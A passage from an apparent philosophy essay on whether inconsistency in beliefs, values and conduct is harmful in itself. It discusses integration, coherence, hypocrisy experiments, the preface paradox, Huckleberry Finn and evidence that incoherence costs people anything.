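Some philosophers, following Frank Ramsey, treat the sure loss as a symptom of inconsistent valuation. The rain agent's two tickets are together worth exactly 1, but her prices for them add up to 1.2. She therefore values the same thing in two ways, whether or not there is a bookmaker. This reading doesn't explain why the inconsistency is bad, so a reductionist who adopts it still has to identify a harm.

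### Breaking under strain

Cottingham bases his argument for stability on a puzzle in Plato's *Meno* about why knowledge is better than true belief when both guide a person equally well. Plato answers that true beliefs tend to slip away, while a chain of reasoning holds knowledge in place. Cottingham thinks that people whose projects happen not to clash are like people with lucky true beliefs. They may live well for years, but their good fortune depends on circumstances that could change.

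He imagines an ambitious politician who starts as a local councillor and refuses bribes, partly because he wants to look honest and partly because he wants to serve the community. The politician also longs to show off with a grand house, and he never asks how these desires fit together. While the bribes are small, willpower is enough to refuse them. Then he becomes a minister. Subordinates defer to him, nobody questions his signature, and he soon starts fiddling his expenses and evading tax. This can happen without any change in his desires, because promotion gives him more opportunities to act on them.

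Cottingham thinks conflicts are dangerous only when people leave them unresolved. Someone who wants to learn both an instrument and a language, for example, can resolve the conflict by deciding how to divide her time.

This makes sense of many scandals, but the argument rests on an invented career, and Cottingham offers no evidence on how often integrated people withstand crises that break others. Integration may also create risks, since someone who has organised her whole life around one project has little left if it fails. Still, the argument gives us two things to look for when assessing stability harm: a conflict that someone has avoided testing and a plausible event that would test it.

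The philosopher Alfred Archer accepts that integration makes a life more stable but doubts that stability alone explains why people admire integration, since a steady character is not obviously a trustworthy one. He argues that integration also makes people more likely to do what they judge right, and he illustrates this with two country doctors from literature.

John Sassall was a real doctor in rural England and the subject of John Berger's book *A Fortunate Man* (1967). As a young man he modelled himself on the tough, silent sea captains in Joseph Conrad's novels. He was proud of being overworked and had patience only for emergencies. If a patient kept complaining without any dangerous symptoms, he recommended more exercise and, if possible, a cold bath before breakfast. In his early thirties he spent six months examining his character and its origins, and decided that a sea captain's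 ideal did not suit a doctor. His new ideal was to understand as much of human experience as he could. Listening to patients now satisfied his curiosity as well as their needs.

Tertius Lydgate, in George Eliot's *Middlemarch*, never makes such an examination. He wants to be a good doctor and to make discoveries, but also assumes that a man of his birth should have the best furniture. He works unpaid at a new hospital, falls into debt and accepts money from Bulstrode, the banker who funds it. A man blackmailing Bulstrode then falls ill at the banker's house. Lydgate forbids alcohol, but Bulstrode lets the housekeeper give the patient brandy, and the patient dies. Lydgate is suspicious but asks no questions, because he is in Bulstrode's debt. Rumours of his part in the death eventually drive him out of the town. He later does well elsewhere, but regards himself as a failure.

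Archer argues that duty often conflicts with people's self-interest, and that the temptation to choose self-interest makes them more likely to neglect their duty. Lydgate had to overcome a strong temptation to keep quiet, whereas Sassall had arranged his life so that he usually wanted to do right by his patients anyway.

Archer also cites research by Jeremy Frimer and colleagues on 25 people who had won national awards for volunteering. The award winners were more likely than a comparison group to have combined their personal ambitions with their moral convictions. This fits Archer's account, but it doesn't show that integration came first, since they may have come to enjoy volunteering after years of doing it. The examples of two doctors, one of them fictional, can't settle the matter either. Sassall's suicide in 1982 doesn't refute Archer's claim about how he treated patients, but it is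 a reason to be wary of using him as a model of stability. Archer also concedes that integration improves people only if their moral views are already reasonable.

His argument extends the reductive view without overturning it. Acting on one's own judgement is part of being an effective agent. If a doctor has decent values, her patients are also safer when she can reliably act on her judgement.

### Whether coherence adds a reason of its own

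So far, the reductionist has claimed that coherence is worth having for its effects. Niko Kolodny denies that there is any demand for coherence as such. He thinks that when attitudes clash, something is already wrong with at least one of them, and the clash is not a further fault.

In *Why Be Rational?* (2005), Kolodny explains why the demand for consistency seems so real. He argues that the pressure a person feels comes from the reasons she thinks she has, a view he calls the Transparency Account. Suppose a doctor believes she ought to refuse a patient a sleeping pill. Telling her that it would be irrational to prescribe it only reminds her of the reasons she already thinks she has for refusing. If she is mistaken and the pill is the right treatment, she may have no real reason to refuse.

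In *How Does Coherence Matter?* (2007), Kolodny turns to the inconsistency itself. Suppose that when the doctor reads her journals she believes the pill is addictive, and when she is tired she believes it is not. The evidence cannot sufficiently support both beliefs, so at least one of them is unjustified, and the evidence already gives her reason to drop it. A rule of coherence would require only that she drop one or the other, so she could satisfy it by dropping the true belief. In *Why Be Disposed to Be Coherent?* (2008), he calls the idea that such rules bind people the "Myth of Formal Coherence" and asks whether there is reason even to be disposed to satisfy them.

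The argument explains why the doctor would not improve her patients' treatment by ceasing to value caution. She would become coherent without changing her prescriptions, which were the problem. The argument works less well when reasons leave a choice open. The woman who is free to cycle to the supermarket or not has enough reason for each of her attitudes, yet they do not fit together. The preface writer presents the opposite difficulty, because her evidence seems to support beliefs that cannot all be true.

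Jason Bridges argued in *Rationality, Normativity, and Transparency* that Kolodny's Transparency Account fails to explain why rationality seems to matter, and Kolodny published a reply in 2009. Way, in *Two Accounts of the Normativity of Rationality*, asks whether rationality is normative in the way that morality and prudence are but etiquette and freemasonry are not. A freemason who gets a handshake wrong has broken a rule, but may have had no real reason to follow it. Way compares Kolodny's account, on which the rules of rationality seem to be like the handshake rule, with a rival on which they have real authority.

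Alex Worsnip defends the authority of coherence. In a talk for the University of St Andrews' *Epistemology Seminar* (2019), he began from the ordinary view that some incoherent combinations of attitudes are irrational and that people ought not to be irrational, so they ought not to be incoherent in those ways. His book *Fitting Things Together* (2021) gives a test for identifying these combinations. Attitudes are incoherent if having such attitudes partly consists in being disposed to give up at least one of them when one sees them all clearly at the same time. Lewis's beliefs about Princeton seem to pass this test for incoherence, since he changed them as soon as he considered them together. Someone who intends to buy coffee but regrets its price can consider both attitudes together and keep them, so the two are not incoherent by this test.

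Worsnip also addresses a problem about deliberation. When the doctor decides what to prescribe, she thinks about the patient, the pill and the queue. "My attitudes would clash" seems out of place among these considerations. If it counted against prescribing, it would count equally against her judgement that she ought to refuse. Worsnip answers that coherence gives people reasons to organise their deliberation in a certain way. The doctor should rule out judging that she ought to refuse and prescribing anyway, and can then choose among the remaining options by thinking about the patient. Similarly, a host with one free chair rules out inviting two more guests, but the lack of chairs gives her no reason to prefer one guest to the other.

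Kiesewetter, in *Review of Fitting Things Together*, contrasts views that base rationality on coherence with those that base it on reasons. If rationality is only coherence, he observes, it remains an open question whether anyone has reason to be rational. His own book, *The Normativity of Rationality*, defends the view based on reasons. That view must account for reasons people cannot know about. If a patient has an undiscovered allergy to a drug, there is a reason not to give it to him, but a doctor who prescribes it is not irrational. Kiesewetter therefore counts only the reasons available to the person. He agrees with Kolodny that incoherent people always fail to respond correctly to some reason, but concludes that this is why rationality matters.

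In *Coherence and Knowability*, Rosa doubts that evidence can explain every case. Suppose the doctor has good evidence that a drug works, but also misleading evidence that the first evidence is poor. Both beliefs may then have support, but it still seems incoherent to think "the drug works, although my evidence does not support that". Rosa proposes that attitudes are incoherent when they cannot all amount to knowledge. If the doctor knew that her evidence did not support the claim that the drug works, then it would in fact not support it, and she would lack the evidence she needs to know that the drug works.

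A reductionist about moral importance does not have to take sides here. Worsnip may be right that people rationally ought to be coherent. Someone is irrational if she believes both that Lyon is north of Paris and that it is not, but she need not have wronged anybody or made her life worse. Kolodny's argument does give a reason to ask, before blaming a harm on a clash between two attitudes, whether the harm would remain if the agent gave up the better one.

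### Two sisters and two firms

The easiest way to test the reductive view is to compare two agents who are equally effective and equally stable, only one of whom is inconsistent. If something is still wrong with the inconsistent agent, the view may leave out a harm.

Two sisters run a successful bakery they inherited from their father. Both say that he was a kind employer. The younger has never seen any evidence otherwise. The elder once read letters, kept in a drawer, showing that he cheated his staff of wages, and she has avoided the drawer ever since. Her avoidance doesn't fit her belief that he was kind, because it makes sense only if she suspects he wasn't. Suppose that nobody will ever open the drawer, and that she would take it calmly if someone did.

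Both sisters are wrong about their father. The elder has also treated the evidence badly, and his old employees are still owed wages. She could remove the inconsistency by burning the letters and forgetting what was in them, but she would be no closer to the truth and the employees would be no closer to being paid. Her main faults are in how she treats the truth and the employees, and these would remain even if her attitudes were consistent.

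Philosophers also dispute whether successful self-deceivers are inconsistent. On the traditional account, the elder sister believes both that her father was kind and that he was not. Alfred Mele argues that self-deception usually involves only the false belief, which the person keeps by treating evidence in a biased way. If he is right, many self-deceivers have a motive for their mistake but don't hold contradictory beliefs. Some people will still feel that hiding from what one half knows is worse than being innocently mistaken, but they may be objecting to dishonesty towards oneself more than to inconsistency.

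The second pair consists of two courier companies that treat their drivers and customers identically and make the same profit. One has published a code of ethics promising that no driver will work unsafe hours, but the code has never affected a decision, so it is a case of decoupling. The other company has published nothing. Real companies rarely differ only in this way. The energy company Enron had a 64-page code of ethics but collapsed in 2001, so a reductionist can easily explain what was bad about the gap between its code and its conduct.

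Even if the courier company never gets into trouble, it has misled any customers who chose it because of the code and any drivers who took jobs there for the same reason. Scrapping the code would stop this, although the drivers would be as tired as before. The inconsistency therefore does some harm of its own, but only because people believed the promise. If everyone in the trade knew that companies didn't follow such codes, the code would do little harm, unless managers used it to dismiss a driver for working hours that they had told other drivers to work.

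### Hypocrisy and the standing to blame

Hypocrisy is a harder test, because many people think it is wrong even when the hypocrite flourishes. Imagine two doctors who prescribe the sleeping pill equally freely. They see the same number of patients, and neither is likely to change. One never mentions the subject. The other is quite content, though she praises caution at every meeting and scolds a junior colleague for prescribing as freely as she does herself.

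If she has never valued caution, her attitudes may be consistent. She wants to be quick and to have a good name, and she can have both by prescribing quickly while advocating caution. The only conflict is then between her words and her conduct. Other hypocrites sincerely accept a rule but exempt themselves from it. A gap between words and conduct can also come from weakness rather than hypocrisy, as when someone swears off cigarettes, tries hard to quit and fails.

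R. Jay Wallace's *Hypocrisy, Moral Address, and the Equal Standing of Persons* (2010) examines what the junior colleague could object to. The colleague may have prescribed too freely, as the doctor says, but he can reasonably ask who she is to complain. Most people want to avoid others' disapproval. By exposing him to it while sparing herself, the doctor treats her own interest in avoiding it as more important than his. Wallace also thinks that anyone who blames others commits herself to examining her own conduct, which the doctor has not done.

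Kyle Fritz and Daniel Miller develop a related account in *Hypocrisy and the Standing to Blame* (2018). On their view, the hypocrite is disposed to blame others for breaking a rule but not to blame herself, although no relevant difference justifies this. In effect, she rejects the moral equality of persons. The right to blame others rests on that equality, so she forfeits her right to blame anyone for breaking that rule. The junior doctor's prescribing may still be wrong, and someone else is free to tell him so.

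Both accounts depend on unequal treatment, which can occur with or without the usual gap between what someone preaches and what they do, as the examples of four doctors show.

| Doctor | Acts against what she preaches? | Blames unequally? | Gives a false picture of her own prescribing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribes freely, scolds the junior, keeps quiet about herself | yes | yes | yes |
| Prescribes freely, scolds the junior and herself openly | yes | no | no |
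| Prescribes carefully, scolds only colleagues she dislikes | no | yes | no |
| Prescribes freely, says nothing | no | no | no |

On Fritz and Miller's account, the doctor who also scolds herself keeps her standing to blame others, although her conduct matches her words no better. The doctor who follows the rule herself but scolds only people she dislikes treats them unfairly. She may be inconsistent in another way if she says that the rule applies to everyone. But if she openly held that it applied only to people she disliked, she would be consistent and still treat them just as unfairly.

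Patrick Todd rejects this diagnosis in *A Unified Account of the Moral Standing to Blame* (2019), arguing that hypocrites lose their standing to blame because they are not really committed to the value in question. He could deny standing to a doctor who scolds herself every evening but never tries to change. The gap between her words and conduct then matters more, because it is evidence that she lacks the commitment. But this evidence can be misleading, since someone committed to caution may still fail repeatedly.

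*Hypocritical blame is associated with reduced prosocial motivation* measured unequal blame in the laboratory by comparing how likely each participant was to profit from another person's pain with how severely that participant blamed others for doing so. The 61 participants first chose between options that earned them more money and options that delivered fewer electric shocks. The shocks were for themselves on half the trials and for an anonymous person on the other half. At least a week later, they rated how blameworthy someone was for choosing the more profitable and more harmful option, without knowing that they were judging the same choices they had faced.

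This kind of hypocritical blame was common, though people varied. According to the paper's title, it was associated with a weaker motivation to help others. This doesn't show that the inconsistency made anyone less helpful, because someone with little concern for others might both hurt them for money and judge them harshly. But the task does measure unequal blame in people who aren't trying to deceive anyone.

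### Experiments on false signals

A different explanation is that people dislike hypocrites for deceiving them. Jillian Jordan, Roseanna Sommers, Paul Bloom and David Rand tested this in five studies, reported in *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (2017). They reasoned that listeners infer that someone who condemns a misdeed does not commit it, so a hypocrite gains a good reputation without earning it.

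The Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us* describes the studies. In the first, 619 people read about a runner on performance-enhancing drugs, a student cheating in a chemistry exam, an employee missing a team deadline and an unfaithful member of a hiking club. In some versions, another character condemned the behaviour. Readers thought better of a character who condemned it, but only if they knew nothing about that character's own behaviour. In the second study, condemning a misdeed improved a character's reputation more than saying outright "I don't do that".

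The third study compared hypocrites with liars. In one story, Becky and a friend discuss someone who downloads music illegally. Some participants read that Becky called this morally wrong, some that she said she never did it, and some read nothing about her response. In every version she then downloads music illegally. The 451 participants used sliders to rate how good, honest, likeable, trustworthy and hypocritical such characters were. Higher scores meant a better opinion, and the average was 44.8 for characters who had said nothing, 36.2 for liars and 32.1 for hypocrites.

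The small difference between hypocrites and liars is the least certain of these results. A replication with 338 participants gave averages of 46.7, 36.1 and 34.6. Liars again scored well below characters who had said nothing, but chance could easily have produced the 1.5-point gap between liars and hypocrites. The replication had too few participants to reliably detect a difference as small as the original one, so it doesn't rule out a real difference. In both studies, wrongdoers who had preached scored far lower than those who had kept quiet.

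The fourth study comes closest to a matched pair. It included "honest hypocrites", who condemned something but admitted that they sometimes did it. Their conduct contradicted their stated values as much as an ordinary hypocrite's did, yet participants thought them no worse than people who did the same thing and condemned nobody. According to the Association for Psychological Science, Jordan concluded that false signalling could fully explain why people dislike hypocrites. In the fifth study, characters who confessed to a different but equally serious misdeed got no such benefit, so the honest hypocrites had not benefited merely from confessing to something.

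This is good evidence that inconsistency by itself adds little to people's condemnation, but weaker evidence that deception explains all of it. A person who says "this is wrong, and I do it too" stops misleading her listeners and also applies the rule to herself, while a person who confesses to an unrelated misdeed does neither. Wallace, Fritz and Miller would therefore also expect the first admission to reduce condemnation, so the fifth study cannot distinguish the two explanations. A better test would use a character who admits breaking the rule but insists that only other people deserve blame for it.

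Other experiments suggest that signals to an audience don't fully explain why people object to hypocrisy. Participants judged a tobacco salesman more hypocritical if he secretly gave money to an anti-smoking cause than if he secretly gave to a cause unrelated to smoking. Because the gifts were secret, they couldn't improve his reputation. The researchers proposed that people also object when someone feels more virtuous than his conduct justifies. The salesman's work and his gifts do conflict, but on this explanation, too, people object to an undeserved benefit, in this case feeling virtuous.

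Admitting one's failings is not always safe either. Writing for the psychologists' society SPSP, members of a team led by Huppert report that people who took an absolute stand against lying but failed to live up to it were judged more favorably than people who admitted that lying was sometimes acceptable. The researchers conclude that admitting moral nuance can hurt a person's reputation more than hypocrisy does. The honest hypocrites in the earlier study had condemned the misdeed without qualification, while the people who accepted some lying weakened the rule itself. If people cared about consistency for its own sake, one would expect them to prefer the speaker whose words matched her conduct.

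These ratings are evidence of what people condemn, which may differ from what is wrong. *The motivated appeal to hypocrisy* proposes that people tend to accuse others of hypocrisy when they feel threatened and want a reason to reject a message. The junior doctor may notice his colleague's own prescriptions only after she has scolded him. His accusation could still be accurate, but how often and how angrily people make such accusations is a poor guide to how bad hypocrisy is.

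### Whether anything remains

On one reading of the contented hypocrite and the courier company, a reductionist may insist that deception and unfairness are separate wrongs that sometimes accompany inconsistency. An ordinary liar deceives people without preaching anything, and a snob may treat people unfairly in keeping with his principles. The reduction would then stand unchanged, because it concerns only what is bad about inconsistency itself.

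This reply is too quick. The doctor's words were misleading because her conduct did not match them, just as her promise to cover the practice caused trouble because it did not match her holiday. If self-defeat counts as a harm done by inconsistency, deception should count too. So should unfair blame, when it comes from exempting oneself from a rule one holds others to. The reduction is stronger if it includes deception and unfairness as well as agency harm and stability harm. It is still a reduction, since it explains what is bad about hypocrisy by what the hypocrite does to other people.

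A third possibility is that something is still wrong when all four are absent. A man might believe that playing cards for matchsticks is sinful and still do it cheerfully every Friday. He tells anyone who asks that it is a sin and that he does it. He blames no one else for playing, has never tried to stop, and will not change. He is irrational by the standard rule on judgement and intention. Is his life in any way worse than that of a friend who plays just as often and sees nothing wrong with it?

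Kolodny's argument gives the reductionist an answer. If playing cards is sinful, both men are doing wrong. If it isn't, the first man has a harmless false belief. Either way, the inconsistency leaves nothing more to explain. Optional commitments need a different answer, because neither attitude has to be mistaken. Suppose the man also intends to learn the piano, though he doesn't have to, and never touches one. He is failing to achieve one of his own goals, which is a mild form of agency harm that the reductionist view already covers.

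The remaining claim is that a person should take his own judgements seriously, even when they are wrong and nobody suffers if he ignores them. Frankfurt's comparison between a divided will and a contradictory belief supports this claim, as does the older idea of integrity. The experiments on honest hypocrites count slightly against it, though the participants rated other people's characters, not how well their lives were going. If a card player took his judgement against playing more seriously, he would spend his Fridays feeling guilty or staying at home, and it is hard to see what he would gain.

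## The view that some inconsistency is harmless or good

Some people may benefit from their inconsistency, or at least have good reason to tolerate it, although the man who thinks it sinful to play cards and plays every Friday gains nothing from his. The case for accepting some inconsistency is easiest to see with beliefs, because an author who contradicts herself in her preface may be right to do so.

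### The author's mistakes

In the preface paradox, which David Makinson set out in 1965, an author believes every claim in her book but apologises in the preface for its errors. She has evidence for both attitudes. She has checked each claim, but she knows that careful authors make mistakes and that her earlier books contained some.

Suppose a book makes 300 claims, each with an independent 99 percent chance of being true. The chance that the book contains no errors is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. The author therefore has good reason to be confident of each individual claim and also to be confident that at least one is false.

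She could become consistent by dropping the apology, but then she would believe that her book is flawless when the odds are about 19 to 1 against it. She could instead cut claims until she could reasonably believe that no errors remained. But even for a better than even chance of a flawless book, she would have to keep no more than 68 claims and cut the other 232, about 230 of which are true.

Her probabilities are coherent, so nobody could make a Dutch book against her for giving each claim a probability of 0.99 and the existence of an error somewhere a probability of 0.95. The inconsistency appears only when she turns these numbers into plain beliefs. Some philosophers conclude that plain beliefs need not all be consistent. Others say that she doesn't really believe each claim and only thinks it very likely. But by that standard people believe very little, since they are rarely more than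 99 percent sure of what they sincerely assert.

This defence works only when the inconsistency involves many beliefs. If *n* propositions cannot all be true, at most *n* − 1 of them are, so their probabilities add up to at most *n* − 1 and at least one has a probability no higher than 1 − 1/*n*. The author has 301 beliefs, counting the one in the preface, so this limit is above 99.6 percent and she can be very confident of them all. Lewis had only three beliefs about the street and the railway in Princeton, so at least one of them could be no more than two-thirds probable. Someone who believes both that a pill is addictive and that it isn't must give one of those beliefs a probability of no more than a half. The family doctor's beliefs about last month's sixty prescriptions are more like the author's because there are many of them.

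### What a mind can check

Even beliefs that someone ought to correct may not be worth searching for. Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016), in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, imagine a person who knows 150 people and holds 20 beliefs about each of them. Comparing every pair of these 3,000 beliefs would take 4,498,500 checks, or about 156 eight-hour days at one second per check. (The paper gives more than six years, which seems to be a mistake.) She would still miss mistakes like Lewis's, because any two of his three beliefs could be true together. Checking every set of three beliefs, about 4.5 billion in all, would take her more than 400 years at the same pace.

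A person could check only the beliefs that matter for what she is doing, but she would have to find them first. Divided belief makes this easier because each situation activates only some of her beliefs. In the unified models that Egan criticises, all of a person's beliefs are "always on", so a real person whose mind worked that way would have to consult her knowledge of *The Sound of Music* before crossing the road. Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo propose describing a believer with a table that lists what information is available to her for each purpose. For example, most English speakers know the word "dreamt", but few can produce it when asked for a word ending in "mt". Their knowledge is organised for talking, which they do far more often than they solve word puzzles.

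Egan has also argued that division can limit the damage from errors. People tend to believe what they seem to see before they have checked it, and some of these beliefs are false. In a fully unified mind, a false belief would affect every relevant decision, and the person might adjust her other beliefs to fit it. Division limits the false belief to some of those decisions and leaves other beliefs intact that can contradict it later.

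The same barriers can also prevent corrections. Lewis was wrong about the directions of the street and the railway but right that they were parallel. Because he kept these beliefs apart, he could not use the true one to correct the two false ones. At General Motors, similar barriers between departments delayed a recall for years.

The efficiency argument supports dividing beliefs better than it supports inconsistency. Someone can store maps of two cities separately without either map contradicting the other. Contradictions are a side effect of the division, and whether to tolerate them depends on how much harm they might do. Lewis risked little more than a wrong turn. A doctor who forgets in the surgery what she has read about addiction puts her patients at risk, so a reminder on her screen is worth the trouble.

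Arkes and colleagues go further and claim that good decisions sometimes violate rules of consistency. In an example they take from the economist Amartya Sen, a polite dinner guest will not take the last apple, but would have taken one if there had been two. The second apple reverses his preference between an apple and nothing, which violates a standard rule of choice that an extra option should not reverse a preference between the others. They also cite a biological model of an animal choosing between feeding places that differ in food and in danger from predators. For some levels of energy reserves, the animal best stays alive if its choices form a loop, with place B chosen over A, C over B, and A over C.

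The guest and the animal break rules about choices, but neither is inconsistent in the sense that matters here. The guest can always be polite, and the animal's only goal is to survive. An observer who sees only their choices will report a conflict that isn't there, as with the shopper who buys more during a festival. The examples are good evidence against judging people by their choices alone, but they don't show that anyone gains from having goals that defeat one another.

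### Huckleberry Finn

Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn acts against his own judgement. Huck is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. As they approach what they think is free territory, Huck's conscience begins to trouble him. He thinks he is helping to rob Jim's owner, Miss Watson, who never did him any harm. He decides to turn Jim in and sets off in the canoe, but when two men looking for runaways ask whether the man on his raft is white or black, he can't bring himself to tell them the truth. He says that the man is white and lets them think there is smallpox on board. Afterwards he feels that he has done wrong and blames his own weakness.

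In *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974), Jonathan Bennett treats Huck's case as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality. Huck never questions slavery. His principles come from a society of slave owners, and he does the right thing only because his feelings for Jim are stronger. Bennett concludes that people should sometimes let their sympathies challenge their principles, though he doesn't think sympathy should always override them. For example, a father who can't bear to hold his screaming child still for a vaccination would do better to follow his principles.

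If sympathy is as unreliable as that, Huck may just have been lucky that his led him to do the right thing. Nomy Arpaly gives him more credit in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003). During the journey Huck has seen that Jim hopes, worries and grieves much as he does, and this makes it hard to betray him. Jim's humanity is also why betraying him would be wrong. On Arpaly's view, Huck is therefore responding to the right reason, although he would not recognise it as one, and he deserves praise for what he does, unlike a boy who kept quiet only because the two men frightened him.

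Arpaly extends the idea beyond morality with the example of Emily, who believes she ought to finish a doctorate in chemistry. Emily grows restless and miserable, leaves the programme, and thinks she is weak-willed. But her misery may be a response to real signs that the work doesn't suit her, which she left out when she decided what was best. If so, quitting was more rational than her judgement that she should stay.

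A forum essay by Kaj Sotala, *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans*, suggests how such resistance might arise. Sotala describes the mind as a set of parts with different goals, some of which block plans that resemble past disasters. The part that makes plans may consider a plan excellent without knowing something that a protective part has learned. Sotala quotes the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, who argued that people would soon wear out their bodies if the part of them that wants to work could switch off sleep.

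Sotala's own example shows that this protection can go badly wrong. Eric learned as a child that disagreeing with people was dangerous, and as an adult he agrees to everything anyone asks. He starts avoiding people so that they won't ask, and eventually becomes exhausted and depressed, which gives him an acceptable excuse for not doing what he promised. Sotala gives no data on how often protective parts are right. He also claims that a person who can't change a habit has not, as a whole system, concluded that changing it would be better. If every failure to act on one's judgement counts as the whole system's conclusion, nothing could show that a person's resistance was mistaken.

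Bennett and Arpaly make the more limited claim that acting against one's judgement is sometimes better than acting on it, and I think that claim is sound. But Huck's inconsistency is good only compared with consistently betraying Jim. If he had also judged that he ought to protect Jim, he would have been consistent, and Jim would have been safer. Instead, Jim's freedom depends on how Huck happens to feel when strangers question him. The same weakness in someone with decent principles would do harm, as it does in the family doctor who judges that she should refuse a prescription and then prints it. Kolodny's argument fits Huck's case well, because the fault is in what Huck believes about slavery, and the clash between that belief and his action is not a further fault.

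### Living with conflicting claims

Huck could become consistent by giving up a false belief. María Lugones, a philosopher who wrote about her life as a Latina and a lesbian, could not resolve her conflict so easily. She wrote that lesbianism was seen as an abomination in Hispanic culture, and that the lesbian community pushed Hispanic values and ways of living to its margins. She needed each identity to stand up to people hostile to it. Lugones did not know whether combining the two would ever be possible or desirable, but she thought she could keep both if she stopped thinking of herself as a single, unified being.

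Cheshire Calhoun uses Lugones's case to argue against the view that integrity consists in having an integrated self. That view seems to imply that Lugones lacks integrity until she merges her two identities or gives one up. Yet the conflict exists because two communities each reject part of her, and giving up either part would mean yielding to the people who reject it. Calhoun thinks of integrity as a social virtue. A person shows it by standing up for her best judgement among others who are also trying to work out what to do, and someone with divided loyalties can do that.

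Archer replies that a self, like a society, can be integrated without being unified. Citizens who disagree about how to live can still form an integrated society if they live together peacefully, every group takes part in decisions, and none is excluded. Following Victoria Davion, he says that a person with two identities has integrity if she keeps them connected, so that each can criticise the other. Lugones meets this condition, since she says that each of her selves understands the other, though keeping them in touch is hard work. Archer accepts that some identities are too hostile to each other's basic goals to be connected in this way.

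Archer's reply answers Calhoun, but it weakens his own account of why integration is good. He values integration because it brings personal and moral goals together, as it did for John Sassall. A person who criticises each of her two identities from the standpoint of the other may still have conflicting goals, so she doesn't gain this advantage. Her self-criticism does help with the danger that worried Cottingham, which came from conflicts that people never examine. Lugones has examined hers, so a crisis is less likely to take her by surprise.

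Conflicts like this also arise between moral demands. In *The Moral Virtue of Doublemindedness*, Donald Beggs argues that it takes a virtue to act well when careful thought has failed to resolve them. A doubleminded person, in his sense, considers the conflict conscientiously and then acts, even though it remains unresolved. She expects to lose something of moral importance and feels the loss when it comes, because she has harmed an innocent person or gone against a value she still holds. The experience leaves her as steady as before, or steadier.

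Beggs takes an example from the philosopher David Carr. Ximene, the heroine of a Spanish legend, loves the Cid, who has killed her father. If she suppressed either her love or her resentment, she would be more single-minded, but Carr thinks she would understand less, because both feelings are grounded in what the Cid is and what he has done. On Beggs's account, she does better to face both feelings, decide what to do, and regret the pain her decision causes.

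Beggs supports this by distinguishing rational consistency, a logical relation among a person's principles, from reasonable integration, a desirable kind of practical stability. He thinks repeatedly facing hard conflicts can either steady a person's character or erode it, and he sees no reason to think it must erode everyone's. Erosion mainly makes people either insensitive, so that they stop feeling the force of one of the conflicting claims, or chronically ambivalent, so that nobody can rely on them to do anything in particular. Someone who avoids both may grow steadier each time she acts as well as she can and accepts the loss, even though her principles conflict as much as ever.

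Beggs adds that a doubleminded person can be wholehearted in Frankfurt's sense, since Frankfurt allows that someone who knows where she stands can still have fierce inner conflict. This is less convincing, because Frankfurt's addict is entirely opposed to his craving, whereas a doubleminded person still gives weight to both claims on her. Beggs can say that she is satisfied with how she deliberated, but she may remain unsure which side she is on.

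He also offers no evidence that these conflicts usually leave people steadier. He argues that they can, and leaves critics to show otherwise. This establishes that doublemindedness might be a virtue, but not that it is safe to encourage. Someone who often has to harm people while regretting it might get used to the regret.

A medical case described by Arkes and colleagues shows how the virtue could be useful. Daniel Merenstein, an American doctor, explained the benefits and harms of the PSA test, a blood test for prostate cancer, to a patient who then declined it. The evidence at the time did not show that early detection saved lives, but did show that screening caused substantial harm. The patient later died of an aggressive prostate cancer, his family sued, and Merenstein's residency programme had to pay a million dollars. Merenstein eventually began recommending the test to all his male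 patients.

A doctor under legal pressure to order a test that he thinks harms some patients can't both follow the evidence and protect himself from lawsuits. He could ease his discomfort by persuading himself that the test benefits everyone. If he orders it but still thinks he is failing his patients, his conduct conflicts with his values, but the conflict gives him a motive to tell patients about the harms and press for a change in the law. Brunsson's city council, which published one plan and carried out another, also tried, in a way, to meet two incompatible demands. But the council concealed what it was giving up, while a doubleminded person admits it, at least privately.

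### The search for losses

These defences would cover only a few exceptions if inconsistency usually made people poorer, sicker or worse informed. Arkes and colleagues searched the research literature for evidence of such harm. They found 107 articles on money pumps and Dutch books that dealt with circular preferences, but none showed a real person being repeatedly exploited this way.

They also looked at preference reversals, in which people choose one gamble but put a higher price on another. Suppose a woman prefers a ticket with a good chance of a small prize to one with a small chance of a large prize, but values the first at $3 and the second at $5. A trader can sell her the second ticket for $5, swap it for the first, which she prefers, and then buy the first from her for $3. She ends up with no ticket and $2 poorer.

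A literature search turned up 1,036 articles, but only four tested whether people who reversed their preferences lost money. In those experiments, people mostly learned to stop reversing their preferences, or at least lost less. In one, the rate of reversals started at 33 percent, halved after three rounds of exploitative trading, and was below 5 percent after the ninth. In another, only 2 of 54 participants were still reversing their preferences after three rounds.

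The participants learned because someone repeatedly took their money and they could see the loss. Without a trader, reversals became rarer with practice in several experiments, but in one that used real money they were as common after six rounds as at the start. People whose values conflict with their conduct seldom get such clear feedback. The family doctor sees no such loss when she prescribes against her judgement, so these experiments give little reason to expect that she will correct herself.

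Arkes and colleagues found hardly any evidence that other kinds of incoherence, such as giving different answers to two wordings of the same question, harm people. In 2011 one of them asked roughly 1,000 researchers on a professional mailing list for examples of incoherence making people poorer, less healthy or less accurate. Respondents suggested ten studies, of which only one seemed worth a closer look. In that study, people placed bets that broke a law of probability, but the bets were hypothetical.

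According to the review, a lack of evidence for costs is not evidence that there are none. Researchers may have thought the costs too obvious to test, or may have looked for them, found nothing, and not published. The searches also covered only particular violations of logic, probability and choice rules. They left out people who fail to live up to their values or whose goals interfere with one another, so the review provides little evidence about most of what makes up fragmentation.

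The review also asked mainly whether inconsistent people harm themselves, although the harm may fall on others instead. It describes an experiment in which 27 judges, law professors and other legal professionals read realistic files on rape cases where the evidence was a DNA match. They reached guilty verdicts 45 percent of the time when the files gave the reliability of the DNA test as conditional probabilities, and 32 percent of the time when the files gave the same information as numbers of people out of a population. A defendant's freedom could therefore depend on how an expert witness expressed a number, even though the judges would lose nothing by it.

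### Coherent beliefs and accurate ones

Evidence that incoherence harms people may be missing because coherence has little to do with accuracy. Someone who is 99.9 percent sure that HIV causes AIDS, and gives a 1 percent chance that it doesn't, is slightly incoherent, because the two probabilities add up to more than 100 percent. Someone who is 99 percent sure that HIV does not cause AIDS, and gives a 1 percent chance that it does, is perfectly coherent but, unlike the first person, is likely to turn down treatment that works.

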